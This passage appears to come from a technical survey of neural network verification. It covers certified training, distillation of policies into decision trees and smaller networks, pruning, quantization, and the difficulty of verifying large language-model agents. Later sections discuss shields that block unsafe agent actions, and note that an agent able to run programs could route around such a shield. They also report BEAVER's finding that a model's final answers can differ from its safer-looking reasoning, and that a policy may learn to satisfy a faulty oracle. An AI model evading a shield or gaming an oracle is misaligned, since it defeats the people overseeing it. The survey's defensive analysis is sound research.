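The adversarially trained networks may be robust even where the verifier cannot prove it. With changes of up to 2/255, attacks failed on 72.4% of the images, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten, even with 1,000 seconds for each. Certified training makes such proofs possible without changing the width or depth, and many of them are quick. Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds to 100 and found the same set of best trade-offs between accuracy and certified accuracy.

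The certified results are probably somewhat too high, because Kaulen and colleagues chose training settings by their results on the test images. This is common in the field, and they did it for comparability. When they chose the settings on separate images, the results were worse. They also found that progress at 8/255 has stalled, with plain IBP still among the best methods.

For policies, the closest evidence so far comes from the two navigation controllers of equal size. The robustly trained one was much faster to verify than the other.

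### Representation or optimization?

At 2/255, accuracy falls by 2.6 percentage points from standard to adversarial training, and by another 6.7 points from adversarial training to SABR. At 8/255, the two drops are 12.6 and 22.6 points. The first drop is roughly the accuracy lost by making the network robust, and the second is the further accuracy lost by making its robustness provable.

The approximation theorem shows that the second drawback is avoidable in principle. Suppose the adversarially trained network is robust on the images where attacks failed. Then some ReLU network classifies the test images equally well, and interval bounds alone can prove it robust on every image where attacks failed. The theorems about exactness do not rule this out, because there are finitely many such images and the adversarially trained network classifies each one with some margin throughout its box. Mirman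 and colleagues suggest that their result helps explain the gap in accuracy, but it applies to boxes that grow until they touch. So either CNN7 is too small to represent such a network, or training fails to find one.

Some of the loss comes from optimization. CROWN-IBP, a certified training method that combines intervals with linear bounds, reached 67.6% accuracy and 57.1% certified accuracy at 2/255 with the settings in *CTBENCH*. Kaulen and colleagues tuned the settings further and reached 76.3% and 60.9% with the same architecture, so the network could already represent the better solution. Part of the improvement came from moving gradually from the ordinary error to the certified one during training, a step that later work had dropped.

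Optimization also explains why loose interval bounds have been successful. Tighter relaxations can bound more functions exactly, but training with them often gives worse results. *CTBENCH*, citing earlier findings, attributes this to the error bound jumping or reacting too sharply when the weights change, which makes it hard to reduce in small steps.

There is also evidence that tight bounds restrict what a network of fixed size can represent. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) studies networks without activations, where each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Interval bounds are exact only if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign, so that nothing cancels. A network with exact bounds, one hidden layer and no zero weights cannot output both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, because the sum requires each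 hidden neuron to give x₁ and x₂ weights of the same sign, and the difference requires opposite signs. If such a network has ten inputs and ten outputs, its overall map has 100 weights, and only 19 of their signs can be chosen freely.

Nobody has measured how much of the remaining gap comes from each cause. That would require finding the best certified accuracy that any choice of weights for CNN7 can achieve, which is far beyond current methods.

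### Width and depth under certified training

Mao, Müller and colleagues measure the tightness of interval bounds as the size of the true output range divided by the size of the computed range. In random networks without activations, tightness falls polynomially with network width and exponentially with depth. Suppose every weight is 1 or −1 at random. An input affects an output through k paths, one through each of k hidden neurons. Most of these paths cancel, so their sum is typically about √k, but interval analysis ignores the cancellation and gives k. The tightness is about 1/√k, or 0.1 for 100 neurons. Each further hidden layer of 100 neurons reduces it by another factor of ten.

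Training with interval bounds reverses most of this and brings the tightness close to 1. SABR and similar methods increase tightness less but perform better, so a network can be provably robust without very tight interval bounds if a stronger verifier checks it afterwards.

In experiments with ReLU networks, Mao, Müller and colleagues found that widening the networks improved the best certified accuracy, but adding layers did not. Extra width gives training more ways to compute a function without cancellation, and each extra layer can loosen the bounds further.

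Kaulen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with five designs, each tuned separately: CNN7 in narrow, standard and wide versions, a shallower CNN5 and a deeper CNN9. The wide CNN7 gave very good results across the range of trade-offs but was not always the best. With SABR, standard CNN7 networks achieved more than half of the best trade-offs, especially those with high certified accuracy. One CNN5 trained with MTL-IBP and another trained with CROWN-IBP were also among the best. The verifier had only 300 seconds per image, which may have favoured the smaller networks.

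### Penalizing unstable neurons

Training can also target unstable neurons directly by penalizing every neuron whose computed bounds have opposite signs. This leaves a verifier with fewer cases to consider, but a stable neuron adds no nonlinearity inside the box. Too strong a penalty would make the network affine around every training example, and a policy could then not change its response where the task requires it.

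Most certified training methods already include a related term, which controls how many neurons are active early in training. Giving this term more weight does not always help. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder 200-class image dataset, Kaulen and colleagues got better trade-offs from CROWN-IBP by giving it less weight than earlier work had. *CTBENCH* found that certified networks have fewer active neurons, so certified training also affects neurons without a separate penalty.

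## Replacing a large policy with a smaller one

Certified training makes a network easier to verify without changing its size. An engineer can also train a large policy, build a smaller one that behaves similarly, and deploy only the small one. The safety proof then has to cover only the small policy, so it doesn't matter if the large one is impossible to verify.

### Why learning can take a larger network than acting

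Large networks are often easier to train than small ones. *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known explanation, the lottery ticket hypothesis. It holds that a network with random starting weights contains a sparse subnetwork that could match the whole network's accuracy if trained alone from the same starting weights. Finding the subnetwork still requires the large network, because the usual method is to train the whole network, delete the smallest weights, reset the others to their starting values and repeat.

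*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) also attributes the success of deep networks to how easily they train, not to the functions they can represent. A trained large policy can supply an action for any state, so a small policy can learn from these examples instead of by trial and error. Researchers call this policy distillation.

### Extracting a decision tree with VIPER

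Bastani and colleagues introduced VIPER, an algorithm that distils a policy into a decision tree. Each internal node of the tree compares one state variable with a threshold and leads to one of two further nodes, until a leaf gives the action. VIPER repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits. In the first round this is the large policy, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
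2. Label each state with the large policy's action and add it to the states from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from all these states, choosing each in proportion to the cost of a mistake there.
4. Fit a new tree to the training set with CART, a standard algorithm.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best. Running the tree itself matters because its mistakes can lead to states that the large policy would never visit.

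The weight of a state s is the most reward that a mistake there could lose, V(s) − min Q(s, a), where the minimum is over all actions a. V(s) is the total future reward under the large policy, and Q(s, a) is the total if the system first takes action a and then follows the large policy. Suppose a cart is balancing a pole. While the pole is upright, the best action might lead to a total of 100 and the worst to 99, so the weight is 1. If the pole is about to fall, the totals might be 100 and 0, so the weight is 100.

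Counting how often two policies agree can be very misleading. In an example from the paper, the best policy walks left along a corridor and turns off at one point to collect a large reward. A policy that always walks left agrees with it everywhere except at that point, and earns nothing. A policy that always walks right disagrees with it almost everywhere, but reaches another reward nearly as large.

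The weighting also keeps the trees small. To get a perfect score in the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes, while an earlier method that weights all mistakes equally needed one with 7,967.

### What VIPER's trees made it possible to prove

The leaves of a tree divide the state space into boxes, with one action in each. A tree with 31 nodes has 16 leaves, so a verifier considers at most 16 boxes at each time step. The table shows the results from 2018.

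| Task | Inputs | Tree nodes | Reward: tree | Reward: large policy | Property proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong | 5 | 31 | 250 | 250 | Never misses the ball (after a repair) | under 5 s |
| Atari Pong | 7 | 769 | 21 | 21 | Action stays the same near five states | under 3 s each |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 4 | 3 | 200 | 200 | Pole stays up for ten steps | 1.5 s |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | None | |

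In a toy version of Pong, a ball bounces around a screen with a paddle at the bottom. Bastani and colleagues proved that a ball starting in the upper half and moving at a permitted speed always returns there within 40 steps. The argument then applies again from the new position, so the paddle never misses.

The first attempt at this proof failed. If the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it, even though the tree had earned a perfect reward in 50 test games. Either adding one node with a safer action for that region or lengthening the paddle slightly fixed the problem. The large policy, which Bastani and colleagues list as a network of 600 neurons, did not fail in this case, but nobody knows whether it fails in others.

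For Atari Pong they had no model of the game, so they measured how much a state has to change before the policy chooses a different action. They also trained a neural network on the same inputs and analyzed it with Reluplex, which took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of five states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Both policies receive the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, not the image on the screen, so the proofs do not cover the program that extracts them from the image.

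The cart-pole proof is weaker than the one for toy Pong because it covers only ten of the 200 steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. When Bastani and colleagues trained a policy to balance the pole in place, both the network and the tree earned the maximum reward, but neither was stable. So they distilled a different controller, designed for stability, into a three-node tree with a linear rule at each leaf. They could then prove that the system returns to balance from a small region around the target.

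### Trees and programs since 2018

Some later methods, such as SYMPOL, train a tree directly, which avoids the errors of distillation. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that SYMPOL's trees averaged 50.5 nodes after pruning, out of a possible 255. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduced SYMPOL, which earned higher rewards than other interpretable policies on every control task when trained with the A2C algorithm. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) keeps distillation but then removes branches gradually, so an engineer can see which cuts change the policy's decisions and reward.

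Other researchers distil networks into programmatic policies, which are short programs made of rules and arithmetic. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) measures how simple such policies are by their running time and memory use. It finds that these measurements can be compared meaningfully only after all the policies are translated into a common language.

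Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, studied drones that exchange messages while they capture three targets on a 20 × 20 grid. They distilled each drone's network into a decision tree with about 1,800 internal nodes. The trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of test states when they used 50 hand-designed features, but in only 78.2% when they used the raw observations.

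Farooq and Iqbal then used PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in random systems. For five drones, 16 of 18 requirements held, including all five safety requirements. The calculated collision probability was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. The calculation took 52 minutes for five drones and almost four hours for seven. The calculation relies on a model of neighbouring drones estimated from simulations, so the probabilities are not strict bounds, even for the trees.

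### When a small policy loses too much

On HalfCheetah, VIPER's tree achieved 96% of the network's reward but needed 9,757 nodes. Such tasks are hard for trees because each leaf normally gives a constant action, while good control often requires an action that changes smoothly with several variables.

A decision tree that outputs a constant at each leaf can be far larger than the network it replaces. Suppose a policy should output the sum of five inputs, each between −1 and 1, with an error of at most 0.1. The sum can vary by at most 0.2 within a leaf's box, so the lengths of the box's five sides can add up to at most 0.2. The box's volume is then at most 0.04^5, while the input space has volume 2^5, so the tree needs at least 312.5 million leaves. A network can compute the sum exactly with ten ReLU neurons, two for each input, and a tree with linear rules at its leaves needs only one leaf.

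*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* similarly warns that SYMPOL may not suit environments that model physical relationships. People also cannot work through the decisions of a deep tree themselves, as *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, so a large tree loses one of its advantages over a network.

### Distilling into a smaller network

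A smaller ReLU network can keep the smooth responses that trees lack. In *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification*, Shriver, Xu and colleagues (2019) removed layers from DAVE-2, a network that steers a car from camera images, and trained each reduced network to imitate the original. They measured error as the average squared difference from the original network's output. They then used the verifier Neurify to check ten properties. Each property requires the steering angle to stay within 10 degrees of the correct one when the pixels of one image change slightly.

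| Layers removed | Neurons | Error | Properties proved | Time per property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82,669 | 0 | 0 of 10 | over 3 hours |
| 2 fully connected | 81,405 | 0.003 | 10 of 10 | under 3 hours |
| 2 convolutional | 77,933 | 0.005 | 6 of 10 | under 3 hours, with one timeout |
| 4 convolutional | 56,621 | 0.008 | 10 of 10 | under 3 hours |
| All but one computing layer | 11 | 0.062 | 10 of 10 | seconds |

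Removing 1.5% of the neurons raised the number of proofs from none to ten, while a network with fewer neurons allowed only six, so which layers remain can matter more than the number of neurons. The 11-neuron network was easy to verify but steered too differently from the original, whose own average squared error on the driving data was 0.008. Distillation took about 11 hours per network, so it saves time only if the engineer has several properties to check or could not verify the original at all.

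### Pruning neurons and pruning weights

Pruning removes parts of a trained network and usually retrains the rest. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues, 2020) compared removing whole neurons with removing individual weights, using networks with three hidden layers that recognized MNIST digits. The verifier ERAN had ten minutes for each of 20 queries to determine whether a small change to an image could alter the network's answer. The table also gives the average time for a fast version of ERAN that only calculates bounds.

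| Network | Hidden neurons | Weights | Accuracy | Bounds only | Queries solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, original | 112 | 52,896 | 98.2% | 2.12 s | 0 |
| Small, weights pruned | 112 | 5,290 | 98.2% | 0.23 s | 14 |
| Small, neurons pruned | 27 | 9,624 | 95.1% | 0.40 s | 20 |
| Large, original | 224 | 110,912 | 98.5% | 6.52 s | 0 |
| Large, weights pruned | 224 | 11,091 | 98.5% | 0.88 s | 0 |
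| Large, neurons pruned | 44 | 19,256 | 96.3% | 1.01 s | 19 |

Removing 90% of the large network's weights made the bounds seven times faster to calculate, but ERAN still solved no queries. Removing weights reduces the arithmetic but leaves almost as many ReLUs that may need a split. Removing neurons reduces that number directly.

However, neuron pruning reduced the share of images on which the small network withstood a simple attack from 32% to 17%. A network that is easier to verify is not necessarily safer, since the verifier may have solved a query by finding a counterexample. Some heavily pruned networks also caused numerical errors in two other verifiers.

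Li and colleagues tested pruning on larger image classifiers, each with seven layers. They gave the verifier β-CROWN up to 300 seconds for each of 200 CIFAR-10 images and allowed each pixel to change by up to 2/255. A channel is a group of neurons that apply the same weights to different parts of the image.

| Training | Part of network kept | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
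| Adversarial | All | 82.4% | 1.5% | 278.9 |
| Adversarial | 35% of channels | 56.9% | 26.0% | 72.9 |
| Certified | All | 54.1% | 43.0% | 6.68 |
| Certified | 13% of weights | 61.0% | 50.1% | 6.65 |
| Certified | 11% of weights (HYDRA method) | 60.5% | 48.3% | 8.75 |
| Certified | 55% of channels | 57.5% | 44.6% | 3.71 |

After adversarial training, pruning made verification almost four times faster but lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points. Li and colleagues attribute both effects to the falling share of unstable neurons.

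After certified training, pruning improved both kinds of accuracy, but removing 87% of the weights saved almost no verification time. The network pruned with HYDRA took 31% longer to verify than the original. The paper lists the same times for several methods on another dataset, which may be a copying error. But the HYDRA network was also slower to verify on CIFAR-10 with input changes of up to 8/255, taking 6.36 seconds compared with 5.83 for the original. The gains in certified accuracy are probably somewhat overstated, because Li and colleagues chose the best pruned network using the same 200 images on which they measured those gains.

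Pruning can also make an earlier proof less useful. *MUC-G4* (2025) reuses parts of a proof for the original network when it verifies a compressed one. This worked well for networks with lower precision, whose neurons mostly stayed in the same state. Pruning could change the neurons' states more, which made the search take more computation. For policies, *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) combines pruning with verification to identify which inputs and connections are unnecessary.

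### Lower precision

Quantization stores weights and neuron outputs with fewer bits, often as small integers. It saves memory and time when the network runs, but leaves the number of neurons unchanged. It can make exact verification harder, because rounding turns each straight piece of a ReLU into a series of steps. With eight bits, a neuron's output can have up to 256 levels.

*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard if the property can involve operations on individual bits of the output. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. It includes all of NP, and most researchers believe it is larger. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) showed that the problem stays in NP for ordinary properties made of linear inequalities,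 so low precision does not always put verification in a harder class.

If the inputs also have low precision, a small policy may not need a verifier. Five 8-bit inputs have about 1.1 trillion combinations, which a computer that evaluates 100 million per second could test in about three hours. This would prove or disprove any property of a single decision, but not properties of the closed loop.

### When a proof carries over to the large policy

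If the large policy remains in use, a proof about the small policy applies to the large one only if their outputs are known to differ by at most some bound ρ on every relevant input. A high rate of agreement does not establish such a bound. The proof must also hold when the small policy's output is replaced by any output within ρ of it.

Farooq and Iqbal show that a high rate of agreement per step can still give a useless bound over many steps. Two policies that start in the same state follow the same path until they first choose different actions. If they disagree in 2.1% of steps, the upper bound on the probability of a disagreement within 200 steps is 200 · 0.021 = 4.2, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. To keep the collision bound below 1%, the trees and networks would have to agree in at least 99.9965% of steps. Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the original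 networks 10,000 times and found a collision probability of 0.2%, which is evidence but not a proof.

Xiang and Shao (2023), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, bounded the difference between the outputs of a large cruise controller and a smaller one for every input in a given set. The large controller had five layers of 20 neurons, and the small one had two layers of five. They combined the two into a single network that outputs the difference, and a verifier calculated a bound of ρ = 1.0234. Following the closed loop for 300 steps took 1.099 seconds with the small controller and 12.355 seconds with the original. The small controller saves time because the large network needs analysis only once, to calculate ρ, instead of at every step.

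However, their method enlarges the small controller's output range by only ρ/2 in each direction. If the large controller always outputs 1 and the small one always outputs 0, ρ is 1, but the enlarged range from −1/2 to 1/2 does not contain 1. The faster calculation therefore does not prove that the large controller is safe unless it still succeeds when the range is enlarged by the full ρ.

Other work applies the same idea to different parts of the loop. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) uses a network in place of a controller that solves an optimization problem, and bounds how far apart the resulting trajectories can be. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) replaces a large model of the environment with a network with five layers of 128 neurons and certifies the error.

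Verification can also guide compression. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) removes neurons that are stable over the inputs under study, deleting those that always output zero and merging those that are always active into the surrounding layers. The reduced network computes exactly the same function on those inputs, so proofs about its behavior on them also hold for the original, but the unstable neurons remain. *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification* (2021) also removes neurons whose effect on the output is provably small. It made networks up to 71% smaller within a chosen tolerance. Most pruning methods offer no such guarantee, as *SimCert* (2026) notes, and researchers usually test only how much accuracy the pruned network loses.

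Counterexamples are easier than proofs to transfer from a smaller network to the original. They require no bound on the difference between the two networks, because running the original on the input shows whether it fails. *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks* (2025) searched pruned image classifiers for inputs that would make the original networks fail, and in most cases this was faster than searching the originals.

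## Policies too large to verify as a whole

Distillation can replace a large policy only if a small network or program can do the same job. That may be possible for a drone controller, but no known method turns a large language model into a few hundred neurons without losing most of its abilities. Language models now act as agents, which are policies in a closed loop. An agent reads a task, chooses an action such as running a program or sending a message, reads the result and chooses again.

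### The gap in size

VGGNet-16, the largest network in the 2026 verification competition, has 138 million parameters. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), about 20,000 times as many as VGGNet-16. In November Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model in the world according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model for long-running agents. Kimi K3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra can each read a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once.

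These two models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. Nemotron uses 55 billion. Using only some weights saves computation when the model runs, but a proof about many inputs may have to cover every combination of weights that those inputs can activate.

Language models are also transformers, which are harder to verify than convolutional networks like VGGNet-16. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's two image transformers were deliberately limited to two and three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, but α,β-CROWN still left many of their properties unproved. Another benchmark in the competition contains image generators, some of them transformers, with up to 68 million parameters. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of its 21 instances, but these networks have only five inputs.

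Memory limits the size of network for which one processor can calculate bounds, but the work can be split between several. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, calculating bounds for a single layer of 262,144 neurons with 4,096 inputs took 26.8 GB on one graphics processor. Using two processors halved the memory that each needed. At four bytes per parameter, Kimi K3's weights alone would fill 234 processors with 48 GB each. A large data centre has that many, so memory does not rule out calculating bounds for such a model, but the bounds would probably be far too loose to prove anything.

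### What changes besides size

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and updates these lists layer by layer. In an attention layer, each token receives a weighted average of values from other tokens. The weight of token i is proportional to e^(sᵢ), where the score sᵢ is a product of numbers that depend on both tokens. Products and exponentials are not piecewise linear, so a verifier cannot divide the inputs into flat-sided regions and solve a linear program in each.

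Suppose three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2, and each e^(sᵢ) can lie anywhere between 1 and 2. No token can have more than 2/(2 + 1 + 1) = 1/2 of the total weight. Bounding each share separately gives an upper bound of ½ · 1 + ½ · 2 = 1.5 on the weighted average. But raising one token's share lowers the others, so the true maximum is (1 · 0 + 1 · 1 + 2 · 2)/4 = 1.25.

In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) proved that the maximum always occurs when every score is at either the top or bottom of its range. Once the tokens are sorted by value, the verifier only has to try about as many combinations as there are tokens, so 1,000 tokens require about 1,000 combinations instead of 2^1000. No method can get a tighter bound from the ranges of the scores alone, but this bound still ignores how the scores depend on one another. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested the method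 on models that classify small images.

Sets of texts are harder to describe than sets of images. A box of pixel values contains every slightly altered version of a photograph, but no simple box contains exactly the texts with a given meaning. The SafeNLP benchmark uses the language model Sentence-BERT to turn several rewordings of one sentence into lists of numbers. The verifier then checks a 128-neuron classifier on the smallest box that contains those lists. The proof does not cover Sentence-BERT, and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

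With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 texts of ten tokens, so testing every text is impossible. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues point out that a verifier that can only run the model must, in the worst case, try them all (*From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, 2026). They propose approximating a one-layer transformer by a weighted automaton, a machine with finitely many states and a weight on each transition. However, their conversion starts by recording the transformer's output for every pair of texts up to a chosen length, and the number of outputs to record also grows exponentially with that length.

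Agents also take many steps. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers that answer immediately can generally compute only what fixed-depth threshold circuits can. A transformer that may write unlimited intermediate text can simulate any Turing machine, so no algorithm can decide, for every such model, whether it will ever write a particular text. Small risks also add up. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of an unsafe action, a run of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of at least one.

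Finally, a verifier needs an exact definition of the forbidden outputs. For ACAS Xu, a few inequalities between five scores are enough. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, note that harmfulness has no complete formal specification and that program security is undecidable in general. They instead use an oracle, a program that reads a reply and returns yes or no. Any proof is then about the oracle's verdict, which may differ from a person's.

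### How hard transformers are to verify in theory

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines how hard it is to decide whether any text makes a transformer encoder give a certain answer. The encoders it studies read a whole text and return one number. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies transformers in which each token attends to exactly one other token.

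| Transformer | Length of text | Arithmetic | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Unlimited | Exact | Undecidable |
| Encoder | Unlimited | Number of bits grows with the logarithm of the length | Undecidable |
| Encoder | At most polynomial in the size of the problem | Exact | NP-complete |
| Encoder | Limit written as an ordinary number | Exact | NEXP-complete |
| Encoder | Unlimited | Fixed number of bits | Decidable, NEXP-hard |
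| Attention to one token | Unlimited | Exact or fixed number of bits | EXPSPACE-complete |

EXPSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory, and it includes NEXP.

The undecidability results assume that the network splits all its attention equally among the tokens with the highest score. They also assume that the network receives each token's position and the sum of all positions up to that token, as exact numbers or with slowly growing precision. Real models spread their attention more smoothly and use a fixed number of bits.

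Bergsträßer and colleagues' result relies on small transformers that accept only very long texts. For example, a small transformer can be built to accept only texts that count through all the four-digit binary numbers in order, such as 0000a#0001b#…#1111c#. The shortest such text has 16 blocks of six symbols, or 96 symbols. With 20-digit numbers, the shortest text has 23 million symbols, although the transformer's size grows only polynomially with the number of digits. Bergsträßer and colleagues extend this idea to construct transformers of size N whose shortest accepted text has doubly exponential length, on the scale of 2^(2^N).

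No real model could read a text that long. If the text must fit in a context window of moderate size, the problem is NP-complete, as it is for ReLU networks. These worst-case results alone therefore do not explain why verifiers succeed on ReLU networks with millions of parameters but struggle with small transformers. Loose bounds for attention are probably a more immediate obstacle to verifying transformers.

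### Bounds for one prompt at a time

A proof about a model with 70 billion parameters is possible if it covers a single prompt. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens and picks one at random, so the same prompt can lead to many replies. BEAVER, a program by Wadhwa and colleagues, calculates guaranteed bounds on the probability that the reply satisfies an oracle.

BEAVER explores the most likely replies first. Suppose it has found an acceptable reply with probability 0.7 and an unacceptable one with probability 0.2. The remaining replies have a total probability of 0.1, so the probability of an acceptable reply is between 0.7 and 0.8. Exploring further can only narrow this range.

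Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt safe if the bounds prove that the probability of an acceptable reply is at least 0.9, risky if they prove that it is lower, and open if they prove neither. They tested 300 prompts for insecure code and 300 for toxic language, each with instructions designed to provoke bad replies.

| Model | Parameters | Code: risky, safe, open | Toxicity: risky, safe, open |
|---|---|---|---|
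| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 103, 54, 143 | 54, 142, 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 117, 59, 124 | 281, 1, 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 billion | 120, 19, 161 | 262, 0, 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 97, 57, 146 | 93, 74, 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 155, 25, 120 | 279, 1, 20 |

To check for toxicity, BEAVER ran the 70-billion-parameter model an average of 511 times per prompt and the 12-billion-parameter model 595 times. The number of runs depends on how many replies are likely, not directly on the size of the network. Verification took about two minutes per prompt.

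However, the replies in these tests had at most 32 tokens, and the number of likely beginnings grows quickly with length. An agent may write thousands of tokens for one task. Each proof also covers only one exact prompt. From the 300 code prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues infer with 95% confidence that at least 46% of all prompts of this kind are risky for Llama-3.3-70B, but this is a statistical estimate rather than a proof.

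### Checking each action with a shield

Another approach is to leave the policy unverified and put a small program, called a shield, between it and the environment. The shield blocks or replaces any action that could make safety impossible to maintain.

Suppose a vehicle is d metres from a wall, moves towards it at v metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. It needs v²/2 metres to stop. The shield therefore allows an action for the next second only if v²/2 will still be at most d afterwards. At 10 metres and 4 metres per second:

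- Keeping the same speed would leave 6 metres, but stopping would take 8, so the shield blocks it.
- Braking would leave 6.5 metres at a speed of 3, and stopping would take only 4.5, so the shield allows it.

Full braking reduces the distance to the wall and the stopping distance by the same amount, so it is always allowed. A vehicle that starts with enough room to stop therefore never hits the wall. This proof does not depend on the policy, so it holds whether the policy has eight neurons or 2.8 trillion parameters.

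*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) constructs shields automatically from rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "the tank never overflows". In its experiments, shielded policies performed at least as well as unshielded ones, and most also learned faster or better. The main drawback is that someone must supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which states.

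A wrong model can make the guarantee worthless. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the vehicle by only 0.8 metres per second squared, a vehicle at 4 metres per second needs 10 metres to stop. The shield would still allow that speed 8 metres from the wall, and the vehicle would hit the wall at about 1.8 metres per second.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) address this by allowing a range of possible environments. Their model gives a set of probabilities for the outcomes of each action, and the shield has to keep the risk below a limit for the worst probabilities in the set. They proved that the shield permits exactly the policies that are safe in this sense. They also combine the shield with methods that estimate the set from samples, so that the set contains the true probabilities with high confidence. In the braking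 example, a shield that assumes 0.8 would be safe on dry and wet roads, but the vehicle would have to slow down earlier, and the shield would still fail on ice.

A shield for an agent that works on a computer could prevent it from deleting files outside one folder or spending more than a fixed amount. Such rules are easy to state, but a rule against manipulative emails is hard to state. The agent must also have no way around the shield. If it can write and run programs, the shield has to restrict what those programs can do as well as check the commands that start them. A shield can itself be a small verified network. The SafeNLP paper suggests using verified classifiers to screen the inputs of larger language systems.

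### Outputs that come with proofs

A shield needs a rule that covers every state in advance. Alternatively, the policy can supply a proof with each output, and a small program only has to check the proof. In the braking example, the policy could submit its next action with a plan for then stopping. The checker would calculate the vehicle's path under the plan and reject the plan if the path reached the wall.

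For software, a language model can write a program and a proof in Lean that the program meets a formal requirement. Lean rejects any proof that contains a mistake, so, as with a shield, the model's size does not matter. The system needs a safe default, such as braking, when the model finds no proof. *Spec2Weights* (2026) applies a similar idea to neural networks. A language model writes a network from a specification, and the certificate covers only that network.

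The proof has to be about the final output, because a model's answer can differ from its reasoning. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled reasoning from two models and examined the cases where the draft code in the reasoning passed the security rules. In 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other, BEAVER proved that the final answer had a more than 10% chance of breaking the rules.

### Guaranteed safe AI

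Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending this kind of guarantee to AI systems in general. In their definition, a guaranteed safe system has a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components:

- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its environment,
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects, and
- a verifier, which provides a proof or comparable assurance that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

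The vehicle's world model consists of the equations of motion and the strength of the brakes, and the specification is that the vehicle never hits the wall.

An unsafe system can have a valid proof of safety if the world model or the specification is wrong. Yu (2026) concludes in the survey *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate predictions are not enough for safety. Errors in observation, memory or planning can also lead to unsafe decisions, and learning from the results can make those errors persist. Because a planner picks actions with good predicted outcomes, it may choose those whose outcomes the model overestimates.

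Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model does not have to describe the whole world. The detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will operate. It should include every effect that matters for the specification and, where feasible, allow for more possibilities than can occur. The guarantee can also be based on a set of world models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn models with measurable errors, and detect and correct deviations while operating.

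These replies are most convincing for narrow tasks. Engineers can measure how well brakes work and allow for the worst case. An agent that negotiates by email affects people, and a model that allowed for everything they might do would probably rule out almost every action.

Specifications are difficult for similar reasons. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that ordinary safety tests use the same oracles as their verifier, so an unreliable oracle makes the tests unreliable too. This is a good argument against preferring tests to proofs, but it does not make the oracle more reliable. A policy that learns to satisfy a faulty oracle may also produce more of the harm that the oracle misses.

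### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Shields and proofs of individual outputs do not require looking inside the policy. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what algorithm a network's weights carry out, could instead shorten proofs about the network itself. Gross and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* by proving lower bounds on the accuracy of transformers that had learned to output the largest of K numbers. The transformers had a single attention layer and no ReLU layers.

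The simplest proof is to run the network on every input. With 64 possible numbers and K = 4, this takes 64⁴ runs, or about 16.8 million. With K = 10, it takes about 10¹⁸.

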